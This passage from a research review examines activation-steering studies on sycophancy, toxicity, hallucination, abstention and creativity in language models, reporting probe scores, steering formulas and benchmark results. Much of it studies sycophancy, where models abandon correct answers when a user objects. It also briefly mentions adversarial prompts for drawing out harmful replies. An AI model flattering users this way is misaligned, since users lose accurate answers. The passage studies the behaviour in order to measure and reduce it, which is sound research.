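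The researchers did the same with real data, leaving out all the conversations about one question at a time because those conversations share most of their text. The pilot's score fell to 0.53. With the full sample, the best layer scored 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, well below the 0.70 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a usable direction.

To see what scores meaningless labels would produce, they shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question and repeated the procedure 20 times. Two standard deviations above the shuffled average was 0.574 for Qwen and 0.581 for Llama. Llama's real score was below this threshold. Qwen's was above it by less than 0.01, which is weak evidence because the score came from the best of 28 layers.

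As a final check, the researchers used the same procedure to find a direction separating prompts with pushback from prompts without it. It scored 1.00 in both models, so the procedure can find a direction. But these prompts are very easy to tell apart, and the first layers may do so partly from prompt length and format. The shuffled labels are better evidence that the study could have detected a subtler difference. The researchers estimate that a score of 0.62 to 0.65 would have comfortably cleared the thresholds from those labels.

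The study covered two very small models and one reading position. Its plan allowed steering only if a direction passed the test, and none did, so it steered neither model. A low score on the test doesn't prove that steering would fail, since Luikham's vectors against lying worked where classifiers did poorly.

### What changes in larger models

The November follow-up found usable directions in larger models. Held-out AUROC was below 0.70 in every model up to three billion parameters, but reached 0.778 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.720 in Qwen2.5 14B and 0.710 in Llama 3.1 8B.

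Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction from the model's activations at every layer. If v has length one, this means replacing each activation h with

h' = h − (v · h)v

On held-out questions, this lowered Qwen2.5 7B's flip rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3), or about a quarter. It had no clear effect on Llama 3.1 8B, whose direction had only just passed, or on Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose direction had failed.

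They conclude that a direction's held-out score predicts whether removing it will work, but three models are too few to establish this. The interval for the 1.5B model runs from a 5.9-point drop to a 2.1-point rise, so the effect there could be as large as in the 7B model. Even in the 7B model, removing the direction left about three quarters of the flips.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had more success predicting which multiple-choice answers a model would give up when challenged. The probability Qwen3 4B assigned to its first answer predicted whether it would later abandon that answer, with an AUROC of 0.797. Adding a probe on activations from before the challenge raised this to 0.841 on questions left out of the probe's training. But Lee compared different questions, where uncertainty about the answer is a strong clue, while Aamir and Bin Adil compared conversations about the same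 question, which removed most of that clue.

### Steering attention heads

Genadi and colleagues reported much higher probe accuracy in Gemma 3 4B, which has only four billion parameters. They challenged answers that Gemma and Llama 3.2 3B gave to TruthfulQA questions, and a probe on Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate at distinguishing cases where the model changed its answer from cases where it kept it. But the paired conversations in their published example are identical until the model's second reply, so a probe could tell them apart only by reading that reply. The model may already have apologised by then, and the probe is detecting a change of answer rather than predicting one.

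The residual-stream probe was accurate but gave a poor steering direction. Probes on individual attention heads gave better ones. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong after a challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
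| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering had a substantial effect on Llama, even allowing for the nine points that random directions also removed, but only a weak effect on Gemma. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, which would mean steering reduced Gemma's flips from 35 to 31. When Genadi and colleagues applied the same settings to two other benchmarks, Gemma's flip rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions. Llama's fell by five to seven points, though the system prompt did slightly better than steering on MMLU.

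The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology. This fits the earlier *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), which traced this kind of sycophancy to particular heads by measuring their effect on the model's output. Steering along a truthfulness direction, as in inference-time intervention, made Gemma's answers more accurate before and after the challenge but hardly changed how often it flipped, so giving a correct answer and keeping it under pushback seem to depend on partly different directions.

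It is still unclear whether the attention heads' activations can predict, before the reply begins, that a model will give up a correct answer. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned every head in their eight models, up to 1,920 per model, and found no more signal than would be expected from the residual stream. Their result does not contradict the steering result, because they read the activations before the reply.

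### Facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues also used conversations with pushback to derive their factual and opinion vectors, which overlapped in Gemma 3 12B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5-mini wrote the opening of each conversation, in which the assistant corrected a false claim or declined to endorse an opinion. The user then objected with one of ten short phrases, such as "No, that's not right", and the model under study wrote the next reply. Gemma gave in on 74.0% of facts and 25.9% of opinions, while Llama gave in on 33.6% of facts and 44.0% of opinions.

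Probes tested on held-out conversations showed the same difference between the models. In Gemma, a probe trained on facts scored 0.91 on opinions, almost as high as the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions. In Llama, the factual probe scored only 0.61 on opinions, compared with 0.92 for the opinion probe. A direction found with trivia questions might therefore miss most cases where Llama gives up a neutral position.

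These probes also use activations from after the reply. A classifier given only the reply's text scored between 0.84 and 0.97, close to the probes' scores, so some of the gap between facts and opinions may come from how Llama words its concessions.

### Tokens, graded features and principal components

Three other methods look for the signal in different places, but they were tested on prompts that include the user's or an expert's view before the model has answered. These tests therefore don't show whether a model would keep an answer it had already given.

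*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* tests models on MMLU questions in which an invented expert endorses a wrong option. The method estimates how much each token in the prompt contributed to the model's choice, then blanks out the five most influential. The steering vector is the difference between the activations with and without those tokens, averaged over up to 50 sycophantic answers. In the best of 30 combinations of model and prompt, steering reduced Llama 3.0 8B Instruct's agreement with the wrong answer from 96.1% to 25.1%.

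This may not be an improvement. A model that always chose the same letter would also agree with the wrong answer about 25% of the time. Two different Llama models ended at exactly 24.3% under some prompts, as one would expect if both always chose the same letter. The paper reports no accuracy after steering that would rule this out. Its formula also adds the influence of the blanked-out tokens instead of subtracting it, which should make the model more sycophantic. The researchers built the vectors and chose the settings using the evaluation questions, so they did not test steering on held-out questions.

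Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, used a scale of sycophancy instead of pairs of opposites. They had a model rewrite each answer to be progressively more sycophantic over three steps, and progressively less so over three more. They then passed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a few of 65,536 features. They kept the features whose average strength never fell from one step to the next.

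A classifier using these features sorted answers as sycophantic, neutral or rejecting with 98.3% accuracy, and did at least as well on three held-out sets of scenarios about culture, office life and policy outside the US. The steering results were less clear. Setting the sycophantic features to zero gave a sycophancy score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as the best system prompt, while a persona vector (built from a written description of the trait) scored 0.43. But the test had only 50 scenarios with widely varying scores, and 0.33 came from the best of ten versions of the method, the rest of which scored between 0.37 and 0.48.

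Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, stretch activations instead of adding a vector to them. They took the activation differences from 200 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers and used principal component analysis to find the 100 or 150 directions along which these differences varied most. An activation then has a part s that lies along those directions and a remainder r, both measured from the average difference μ. The method changes it to

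h' = μ + β²s + βr

A β of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. In tests, values above 1 generally made the models more honest and values below 1 made them more sycophantic. The formula scales s by the same factor whichever way s points, so it doesn't explain this result.

Chen and colleagues chose the layer and the number of directions using the same 200 pairs, but tested behaviour on three datasets not used for those choices. Across three models with seven to nine billion parameters, the largest shift in each direction averaged 15.4 percentage points. The rank correlation between β and honesty averaged 0.92, compared with −0.12 for contrastive activation addition, where a larger coefficient often had the wrong effect. But the method is sensitive to its settings. Changing the exponent on β from 2 to 1.5 lowered the correlation to 0.32, and using a different number of directions lowered it to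 0.09.

### When the model should change its answer

A model that never changes its answer under pushback also keeps its mistakes. In the September study, pushback led the two small models to correct only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers, far below the rate at which they gave up correct ones. The gap was smaller in larger models, and at seven to eight billion parameters, giving up a correct answer and correcting a wrong one were about equally common.

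Lee found that the balance also depends on how much the model may write before settling on a final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3 4B gave up 8.4% of its correct answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% but corrected 43.2%. If a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the correction rate and k the rate of giving up correct answers, the change in accuracy is

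(1 − a)c − ak

Here a was 0.66, so the user's unexplained doubt raised the model's accuracy by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or 5.7 percentage points.

Lee built a vector from the difference between Qwen3 4B's activations before it kept a correct answer and before it gave one up. Adding the vector reduced abandoned correct answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. Buchan's test showed a similar loss of deserved agreement. Lee read these answers without letting the model reason first, so the trade-off could be milder with full replies. In OLMo 2 7B, which could write up to 256 tokens, the vector did no better than a random one.

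Steering attention heads may preserve more self-correction. Genadi and colleagues report accuracies which imply that, after a challenge, Gemma corrected about 24% of its wrong answers without steering and 39% with it, while Llama corrected about 25% without steering and 22% with it.

Lee also tried applying the vector only when a classifier judged the first answer to be correct. This raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy by at most 0.4 points, whereas a perfect classifier would have raised it by 6.9 points.

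## Toxic language

Toxic language here means profanity, insults and demeaning remarks about groups of people. A test for it only needs to examine what the model wrote, whereas a test of sycophancy must also establish whether the user was right. Software can score toxicity easily, so researchers often use it to compare steering methods. Several methods have cut the share of toxic replies by more than 80%, but it is less clear how much they reduce the toxicity a person would notice.

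### How researchers measure toxicity

Most toxicity tests give a model the start of a text and let it continue. RealToxicityPrompts, the most common benchmark, consists of unfinished sentences meant to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) sampled ten continuations of each prompt, because a model may produce abusive text only some of the time, and used a classifier to label each one as toxic or not. The classifier labeled 6.52% of the continuations from unsteered Gemma 3 4B as toxic.

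Two other datasets test different kinds of abuse. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 demographic groups. ParaDetox pairs each toxic sentence with three human-written polite versions. These also make good contrast pairs because the toxic and polite sentences are about the same thing.

Some studies report the classifier's average score instead of a toxicity rate. If two continuations score 0.45 and 0.05, the average is 0.25, but the toxicity rate is zero because neither passes the usual threshold of 0.5. The two kinds of figure therefore cannot be compared. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, preferred the average because the right threshold depends on the audience and the use.

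Toxicity classifiers may miss abuse that depends on context, and they can rate nonsense as non-toxic. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), contrastive activation addition at every layer of DeepSeek 7B cut toxic continuations from 4.30% to 0.07%. But the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.49 to over 1,000, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 23%, slightly below guessing. Checking one classifier against another helps only a little, because both could make the same mistakes. Goyal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between two popular classifiers.

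### Choosing attention heads

Inference-time intervention steers the attention heads with the most accurate probes, but a probe can be accurate because its head tracks something that merely accompanies toxicity, such as topic. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks heads by an estimate of the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that a text would be toxic with a given feature and not toxic without it.

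Nobody can observe the same text both with and without the feature, so they estimate a lower bound from recorded activations. They fit a linear model that predicts toxicity from a head's output and from 32 numbers summarising what all the heads share, such as topic and style. For each text, let a be the head's contribution to the prediction and b the contribution of the shared factors, both measured from their averages. Apart from a scaling factor, the head's score is the sum over all texts of

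a² + 2ab = (a + b)² − b²

A head therefore scores highly if including it makes predicted toxicity vary much more than the shared factors do alone. The score is still calculated from observed data, so steering the chosen heads tests more directly whether they affect toxicity.

Steering 36 heads chosen by Wang and colleagues' new ranking, with a coefficient of 5, lowered Llama 3 8B's average toxicity on ParaDetox from 0.475 to 0.364. Choosing the heads by probe accuracy lowered it to 0.379. Perplexity rose from 13.00 to 13.44 with the new ranking and to 14.95 with probe accuracy, so on this model the new ranking mainly limited the rise in perplexity. Its advantage in reducing toxicity was larger on Qwen 7B, where toxicity fell from 0.456 to 0.381, compared with 0.435 for probe accuracy. On Vicuna 13B, the best of four settings lowered toxicity only from 0.213 to 0.204, which is poor support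 for the paper's statement that the method generalises to larger models.

Two people also rated 60 of Llama's outputs without knowing which method produced them. They judged 24.0% toxic without steering, 20.3% with the heads chosen by probe accuracy and 18.4% with the new ranking. The two steered results differ by about one output in 60, so the ratings cannot show which ranking is better.

Stronger steering nearly eliminated toxicity but made the text much less fluent. Steering 72 heads with a coefficient of 10 lowered Llama's toxicity to 0.011, but it also raised perplexity to 29.88 and lowered the fluency score to 0.45 out of 2. In Mistral 7B, raising the coefficient on 18 heads from 2 to 5 lowered toxicity from 0.289 to 0.046 and raised perplexity from 9.47 to 71.76. Wang and colleagues did not report MMLU scores. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 51.4% to 48.4%, but they steered only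 18 heads in that test, compared with 36 in the main toxicity test.

### Matching whole distributions

A difference in means does not capture a difference in spread. Suppose one number in the activations takes the values 1, 3 and 5 on toxic sentences and 2, 3 and 4 on non-toxic ones. Both averages are 3, so the difference in means is zero and steering by that difference would not change this number. Halving each toxic value and adding 1.5 gives the non-toxic values 2, 3 and 4.

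Rodríguez and colleagues learn such a map for every number they steer:

z' = ωz + b

To score a map, they sort the mapped toxic values and the non-toxic values, then average the squared differences between values of the same rank. In the example, the score is ⅔ before the map and zero after it. They add up the scores over all numbers and layers and train all the maps together, so each layer's map accounts for the changes made by earlier maps. Training took about nine minutes and used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences.

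On Gemma 2 2B, the learned maps reduced toxic continuations from 4.00% to 0.73% and MMLU accuracy from 53.0% to 52.2%. Contrastive activation addition at every layer reduced toxic continuations almost as much, to 0.80%, but it lowered MMLU accuracy to 26.9%.

The maps were less effective on Qwen 7B, where toxicity fell from 3.92% to 1.88%, and from 25.2% to 15.4% on a harder set of 2,546 prompts. Changing only about 1% of the numbers in that model removed about as much toxicity and did slightly less damage. Instructing the models to continue the text in a non-toxic way raised toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts in three of the four models, though it lowered toxicity slightly on the harder prompts.

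### Feedback control

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow a controller that engineers use in factories and robots. At each layer k they measure the gap r(k), which is the difference in means between non-toxic and toxic examples that remains after steering the earlier layers. The vector they add is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i (sum of the earlier gaps) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

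Ordinary steering uses only the first term, which by their analysis tends to leave part of the gap. The second term grows while a gap persists, and the third reduces overshooting. If the gaps at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2, and the three constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the push at the third layer is 2 + 0.1 × 7 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.65, compared with 2 for ordinary steering.

Toxicity as measured by the classifier fell about eightfold, from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama 3 8B. The paper also reports an eightfold reduction for toxicity as measured by a model judge, but the judge's figures fell only 4.6-fold in Gemma (from 13.42% to 2.90%) and 3.4-fold in Llama (from 15.00% to 4.36%). The judge flagged about three times as many continuations as the classifier before steering and about six times as many after. Either steering mostly removed the kind of toxicity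 that the classifier detects, or many of the judge's remaining flags were false alarms.

Skifstad and colleagues point out that, despite the method's name, its vectors are fixed before the model starts writing, so they cannot respond to the text. Their own controller responds by pushing each activation in proportion to its distance from a target. On Llama 3 8B, it lowered toxicity from 5.14% to 0.12% without lowering MMLU accuracy. On Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell from 4.16% to 0.18%, but the perplexity of the model's writing rose from 8.95 to 12.26, more than under any other method they tried.

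They also reran the rival methods. On Llama, five of these had similar toxicity after steering, between 0.56% and 0.70%, but MMLU accuracy ranged from 47.8% for simple activation addition to 66.8% for the controller from Nguyen and colleagues. On Qwen2.5 14B, that controller did not reduce toxicity, which was 3.26% before steering and 3.52% after.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The methods so far build their directions from toxic and non-toxic examples. A sparse autoencoder supplies a ready-made dictionary of directions instead. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few entries from a long list:

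h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The first step turns x into a list of feature strengths, h, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second step adds up the directions of the active features to give x̂, a close copy of x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

Goyal and colleagues ran a list of profane and derogatory words through such autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They took the features that responded most and checked their descriptions by hand, which left three to eight per layer. They tried either setting a feature to zero or subtracting a fixed multiple of its direction. If an activation contains 3 units of an insult feature, zeroing removes all 3, while subtracting 5 leaves −2. Subtraction also changes activations that contain none of the feature,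 moving them from 0 to −5.

Zeroing lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Subtraction lowered it further. GPT-2's toxicity fell close to zero, but nearly all the sampled continuations were incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5, and its output remained about as fluent as before. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma saw toxicity fall from 0.31 to about 0.12 at best.

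Goyal and colleagues used seven other benchmarks instead of MMLU and perplexity, and the largest drop was about 6%. GPT-2's scores stayed stable at a steering strength that had ruined its writing, so stable benchmark scores are weak evidence that a steered model still writes well.

After steering, Gemma's toxicity was 0.062 higher on average with a dictionary of 65,000 features than with one of 16,000, because the toxic features had split into narrower ones. Steering with the sum of the narrower directions reduced the gap to 0.01.

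### Steering only where the text calls for it

Most text is harmless, so a constant push mostly disturbs activations that need no correction. The honesty experiments dealt with this by steering only tokens below a threshold. Goyal and colleagues tried steering only when a toxic feature was active, which kept GPT-2 much more fluent but removed less toxicity. Fereidouni and colleagues go further and decide separately for each number in the activation:

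h' = h + α g(h) (s ⊙ p(h) ⊙ v)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gate g(h) applies to the whole token and comes from one of two earlier methods, either CAST, which switches steering on or off, or DSAS, which scales it using a probe's output. The list s contains a 0 for every number that barely differs between toxic and non-toxic examples and a 1 for the rest. The list p(h) changes from token to token and contains a 0 for every number whose current value already looks non-toxic. The method treats the toxic and non-toxic values as two bell curves and checks which one makes the current value more likely. For example, if a number averages 3 on toxic text and 1 on other text, with equal spread, the method steers it only when it is above 2.

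Fereidouni and colleagues compared methods by the lowest toxicity each reached while keeping perplexity no more than 5% above, and MMLU no more than 3% below, the unsteered model's. On Gemma 3 4B, DSAS alone lowered toxicity from 6.52% to 3.52%, and adding the two lists lowered it to 0.48%. On Qwen3 1.7B, DSAS alone lowered toxicity from 6.42% to 4.06%, and adding the two lists lowered it to 2.32%. Using p(h) without s gave a lower toxicity on Qwen3 1.7B, 1.86%.

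The table shows the costs in the three studies that used RealToxicityPrompts and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Source and model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 4.00% → 0.73% | 14.79 → 15.46 | 53.0% → 52.2% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues, Qwen 7B | 3.92% → 1.88% | 10.67 → 10.83 | 74.3% → 73.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 4.17% → 0.51% | 13.98 → 15.22 | 53.1% → 51.3% |
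| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 5.80% → 0.72% | 9.06 → 9.56 | 65.3% → 64.5% |
| Fereidouni and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B | 6.52% → 0.48% | 16.06 → 16.54 | 58.6% → 56.9% |
| Fereidouni and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B | 6.42% → 2.32% | 13.43 → 14.07 | 53.9% → 53.8% |

The MMLU figures from Fereidouni and colleagues are the average probability assigned to the correct answer, a more sensitive measure than accuracy. All the side effects are small compared with those of truthfulness steering, which doubled Vicuna's perplexity. Toxic text may be easier to avoid than false text because there are many acceptable ways to continue a sentence but often only one true answer to a question.

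### Training on 4chan

Steering can only use a direction that the model has learned. Developers usually filter toxic text out of the training data, which may leave a model with a poor representation of toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), from the group behind inference-time intervention, tested adding toxic text instead. They trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its unrestricted discussions. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%.

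Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has more features to represent than it has numbers in an activation, so the features' directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature j:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|

where every direction v has length one. In a toy model with 12 features and only four numbers per activation, a feature that was rare in training was more entangled than the rest, and it became less so as they added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training data, pushing along its direction will probably move unrelated things as well.

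In the larger models, the researchers trained probes on every attention head to recognise toxic statements from ToxiGen. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, but more heads had highly accurate probes, which matters because the researchers steered only the best 30 heads. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words in the 4chan model, compared with about six in the clean one.

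The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss is the model's average error in predicting ordinary web text.

| Training data and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
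| 10% 4chan, none | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. Even weak steering reversed this and barely raised the loss. At higher strengths, the 4chan model's advantage depended on the benchmark. With medium steering, it had about the same loss as the clean model with strong steering (2.85 and 2.88). It was then far less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The probes came from ToxiGen, and if the steering directions did too, that might explain part of the difference between the benchmarks.

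Toxicity after steering was lowest with 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's level. The 4chan text also helped with preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers. After this training, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.67 for the clean model and 13.02 for the 10% model. Adding 4chan text did not lower MMLU accuracy, but these small models scored only 31% to 33%, not far above guessing.

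### Character or choice of words

These experiments give little direct evidence about a model's character. A gentler character should show in ordinary conversation as well as under provocation, but the experiments mostly score short continuations of provocative text. In the tests by Goyal and colleagues, the continuations were only 20 tokens long.

Some of the results look like a change of vocabulary, which is what one would expect because the features were chosen with a list of rude words. When Goyal and colleagues asked the steered, instruction-tuned Gemma about the history of swear words and the harm done by slurs, it answered much as it had before steering but censored some of the offensive words. They consider this the ideal outcome, because the model keeps its knowledge of abusive language without producing any.

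In other examples, steering changes more than vocabulary. In one published by Wang and colleagues, the unsteered Llama output endorsed the idea that women should obey their husbands, while the steered output called it outdated. In another, "You are such a piece of trash" became a complaint that the person was behaving very poorly and pushing people away, which is more polite but still hostile. These examples are too few to show which kind of change is typical.

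Steering may also affect which subjects a model discusses. The tokens closest to the toxicity directions found by Li and colleagues include "hate" and "stupid", but also "Gay" and "Jews". Steering away from such a direction could make a model less likely to mention these groups. Counting neutral mentions of the groups before and after steering would test this.

The best hint of a broader change comes from Li and colleagues' test of their models on 200 adversarial prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Strong steering against toxicity lowered the prompts' success rate from 80% to 46% in the clean model and from 82% to 38.5% in the 4chan model. But it also raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which nearly doubles its perplexity. A model that writes badly is also worse at giving harmful instructions, so this may explain part of the 4chan model's drop.

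## Hallucination and creativity

Unlike toxicity, hallucination is hard to recognise from the text alone. Steering studies have measured it in at least three ways: by whether a model invents details, answers trivia questions wrongly, or answers when it should have admitted ignorance. A change that helps on one measure can hurt on another. A model that declined every question would avoid every false statement, as it would on TruthfulQA, but would get no trivia question right. The choice of measure therefore affects how to interpret a November 2026 finding that hallucination and creativity share mechanisms, so that steering a model away from one also reduces the other.

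### Inventing details

For the Llama 2 study, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 write two-option questions in which one option is a hallucination, and built the vector from 1,000 of them. Some questions contain a false premise, which one option accepts and the other rejects. One example is a question about what evidence shows that the Marauder's Map, a magical object from the Harry Potter books, influenced the US decision to enter the First World War. Other questions have no false premise, and the hallucinated option contains made-up information.

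| Model and measure | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, probability of the hallucinated option | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 7B, probability of the hallucinated option | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 7B, judge's score for written answers (0 to 10) | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |

Unlike the sycophancy vector, the hallucination vector moved every score in the intended direction, but it affected written answers much less than multiple-choice answers. Subtracting it halved the 7B model's probability of choosing the hallucinated option but lowered the model's score on written answers by only a fifth.

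In the published example, a user claimed that Mexican tacos are often made with pages from old books and asked about the traditional filling. The positively steered model invented a name for the dish, "tortas de libros", and listed shredded meat with onion, garlic and cilantro. The negatively steered model said the claim about book pages was inaccurate.

Instructing the 13B model in a system prompt to be accurate and think critically lowered the probability of the hallucinated option to 0.47, compared with 0.42 for the vector. Using both also gave 0.42. Finetuning the 7B model on the accurate options increased hallucination in written answers, raising the score from 3.28 to 3.96.

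The accurate options in the published questions reject a claim, as many of TruthfulQA's true answers do, so the vector may partly capture a readiness to contradict the user. The open questions came from the same collection, where rejecting the premise is often the right reply. Subtracting the vector also lowered the 13B model's MMLU score by 0.06, the largest loss from any of the seven vectors. A vector for accuracy in general should not lower that score. Asking the steered model about surprising but true claims would show whether it rejects those too.

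### Deciding whether to answer

A model can also avoid inventing things by admitting that it doesn't know. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built a vector for this in Qwen3 4B. They took questions about real things and swapped in fictional names of the same type. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" might become a question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. The vector is the difference in mean activations between the real and fictional questions, measured at the last token of the question over 64 pairs.

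They tested the vector on 128 new pairs. Adding it at some middle layers made the model decline more questions about fictional things, but also more about real ones. Subtracting it made the model answer more questions about fictional things. Random vectors had no effect. Vectors built from separately collected sets of answerable and unanswerable questions had a weaker effect, another sign that closely matched pairs help.

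The judge recorded only whether the model declined, so we don't know whether it would have got the newly declined questions wrong. The pairs also test whether the model recognises a name more than whether it can answer the question. A model may recognise a real novel but be unable to name its author.

Admitting ignorance and refusing a harmful request have different causes, as *Dr. No* (2026) points out, but their vectors overlap. Itai and colleagues built a harmful-request vector from harmful and harmless instructions. Its cosine similarity with the vector for admitting ignorance was 0.19, while two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In one example, they asked who played a character named Susie Trenton in a film. The unsteered model reasoned that it didn't recall such a character. When they subtracted the harmful-request vector, it named an actress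 who doesn't exist. Steering a model to refuse less could therefore make it hallucinate more.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before the model writes anything, they compute a margin:

Δ = score of the top token that starts an answer − score of the top token that starts an admission of ignorance

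A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the margin's sign matched the model's behavior in 97.6% of cases. The attention heads and MLPs found to affect the margin made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

They multiplied the outputs of these components by factors of up to three instead of adding a vector. Amplifying the abstaining components cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the overall error rate would barely change, from 30.8% to 30.6%, because the models abstained more often without getting better at distinguishing the two kinds.

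As with truthfulness, reading the components with a classifier worked better than amplifying them. A small classifier trained on their contributions to the margin made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone, and needless abstentions fell to 12.7%. MERA, an activation-steering method run for comparison, averaged about 61%.

### Steering a story

Psychologists often divide creativity into divergent thinking, which produces many different ideas, and convergent thinking, which finds a solution that works. Steering studies have mostly targeted divergent thinking.

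Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity*, steered story writing in Llama 3 8B. They took 500 creative writing prompts and had GPT-4o write a dull version of each. In one pair, the creative prompt describes a space tanker that crashes and spills its cargo, while in the dull version the tanker delivers its cargo without incident. They computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at layer 8, rescaled it to length one and added it with a coefficient of 3 while the model wrote stories from dull prompts.

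When Llama 3 8B and 70B rated stories from 0 to 9, they often gave scores of about 7 whether or not the stories were steered. Comparing stories in pairs was more informative. The 70B model did about as well as the study's single human annotator at picking the steered story as more creative, with agreement above 70%, but the 8B model judged its own stories poorly. The researchers also scored stories by how closely their activations matched the creativity vector. Steered stories scored higher, but this is partly circular because steering adds that vector to the activations.

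The vector may also capture eventfulness more than creativity, since the dull prompts mostly specify that nothing much happens. In one test, the prompt described survivors of an apocalypse who obey a Magic Eight Ball, "but nothing particularly significant happens". The unsteered model discussed the premise and asked the user a question about it, while the steered model began a story in which a leader named Arin asks the ball whether they will find salvation. The steered text is livelier, but it seems to be moving away from the uneventful story in the prompt. Olson and colleagues say their vector is tied to creative writing and its usual subject matter.

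### From word lists to open-ended tasks

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) tested creativity steering on six models and with far more people. Their own method changes a model's weights. They run the model on creative prompts such as "Surprise me" and on plain ones such as "Be precise", and score each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the activations that pass through it. They pick the weights that score highly on the creative prompts but not on the plain ones and multiply them by 1 + α. The method needs no training and no examples of creative answers.

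They compared it with contrastive activation addition on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. The score uses the first seven valid words and averages over every pair:

score = 100 × average of (1 − cosine similarity of the two words)

Three words with pairwise similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would score 80. A reference group of 9,297 people averaged 78.26.

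On average, activation steering put the models at the 93.9th percentile of human scores, and the weight changes put them at the 94.1st. But the steering vector came from the test itself, as the difference between the model's activations on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring quarters of its word lists. A vector built from the same general prompts as the weight changes reached only the 87.8th percentile, no better than putting examples of creative prompts in the input (87.9th).

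Schapiro and colleagues then tested the models on two open-ended tasks: listing unusual uses for a brick, a paperclip or a fork, and designing a challenge for a game show. Each of 720 people rated five unsteered and five altered responses without knowing which were which. The weight changes raised originality ratings by 0.36 standard deviations on the first task and 0.40 on the second. Activation steering gave no reliable improvement on either task.

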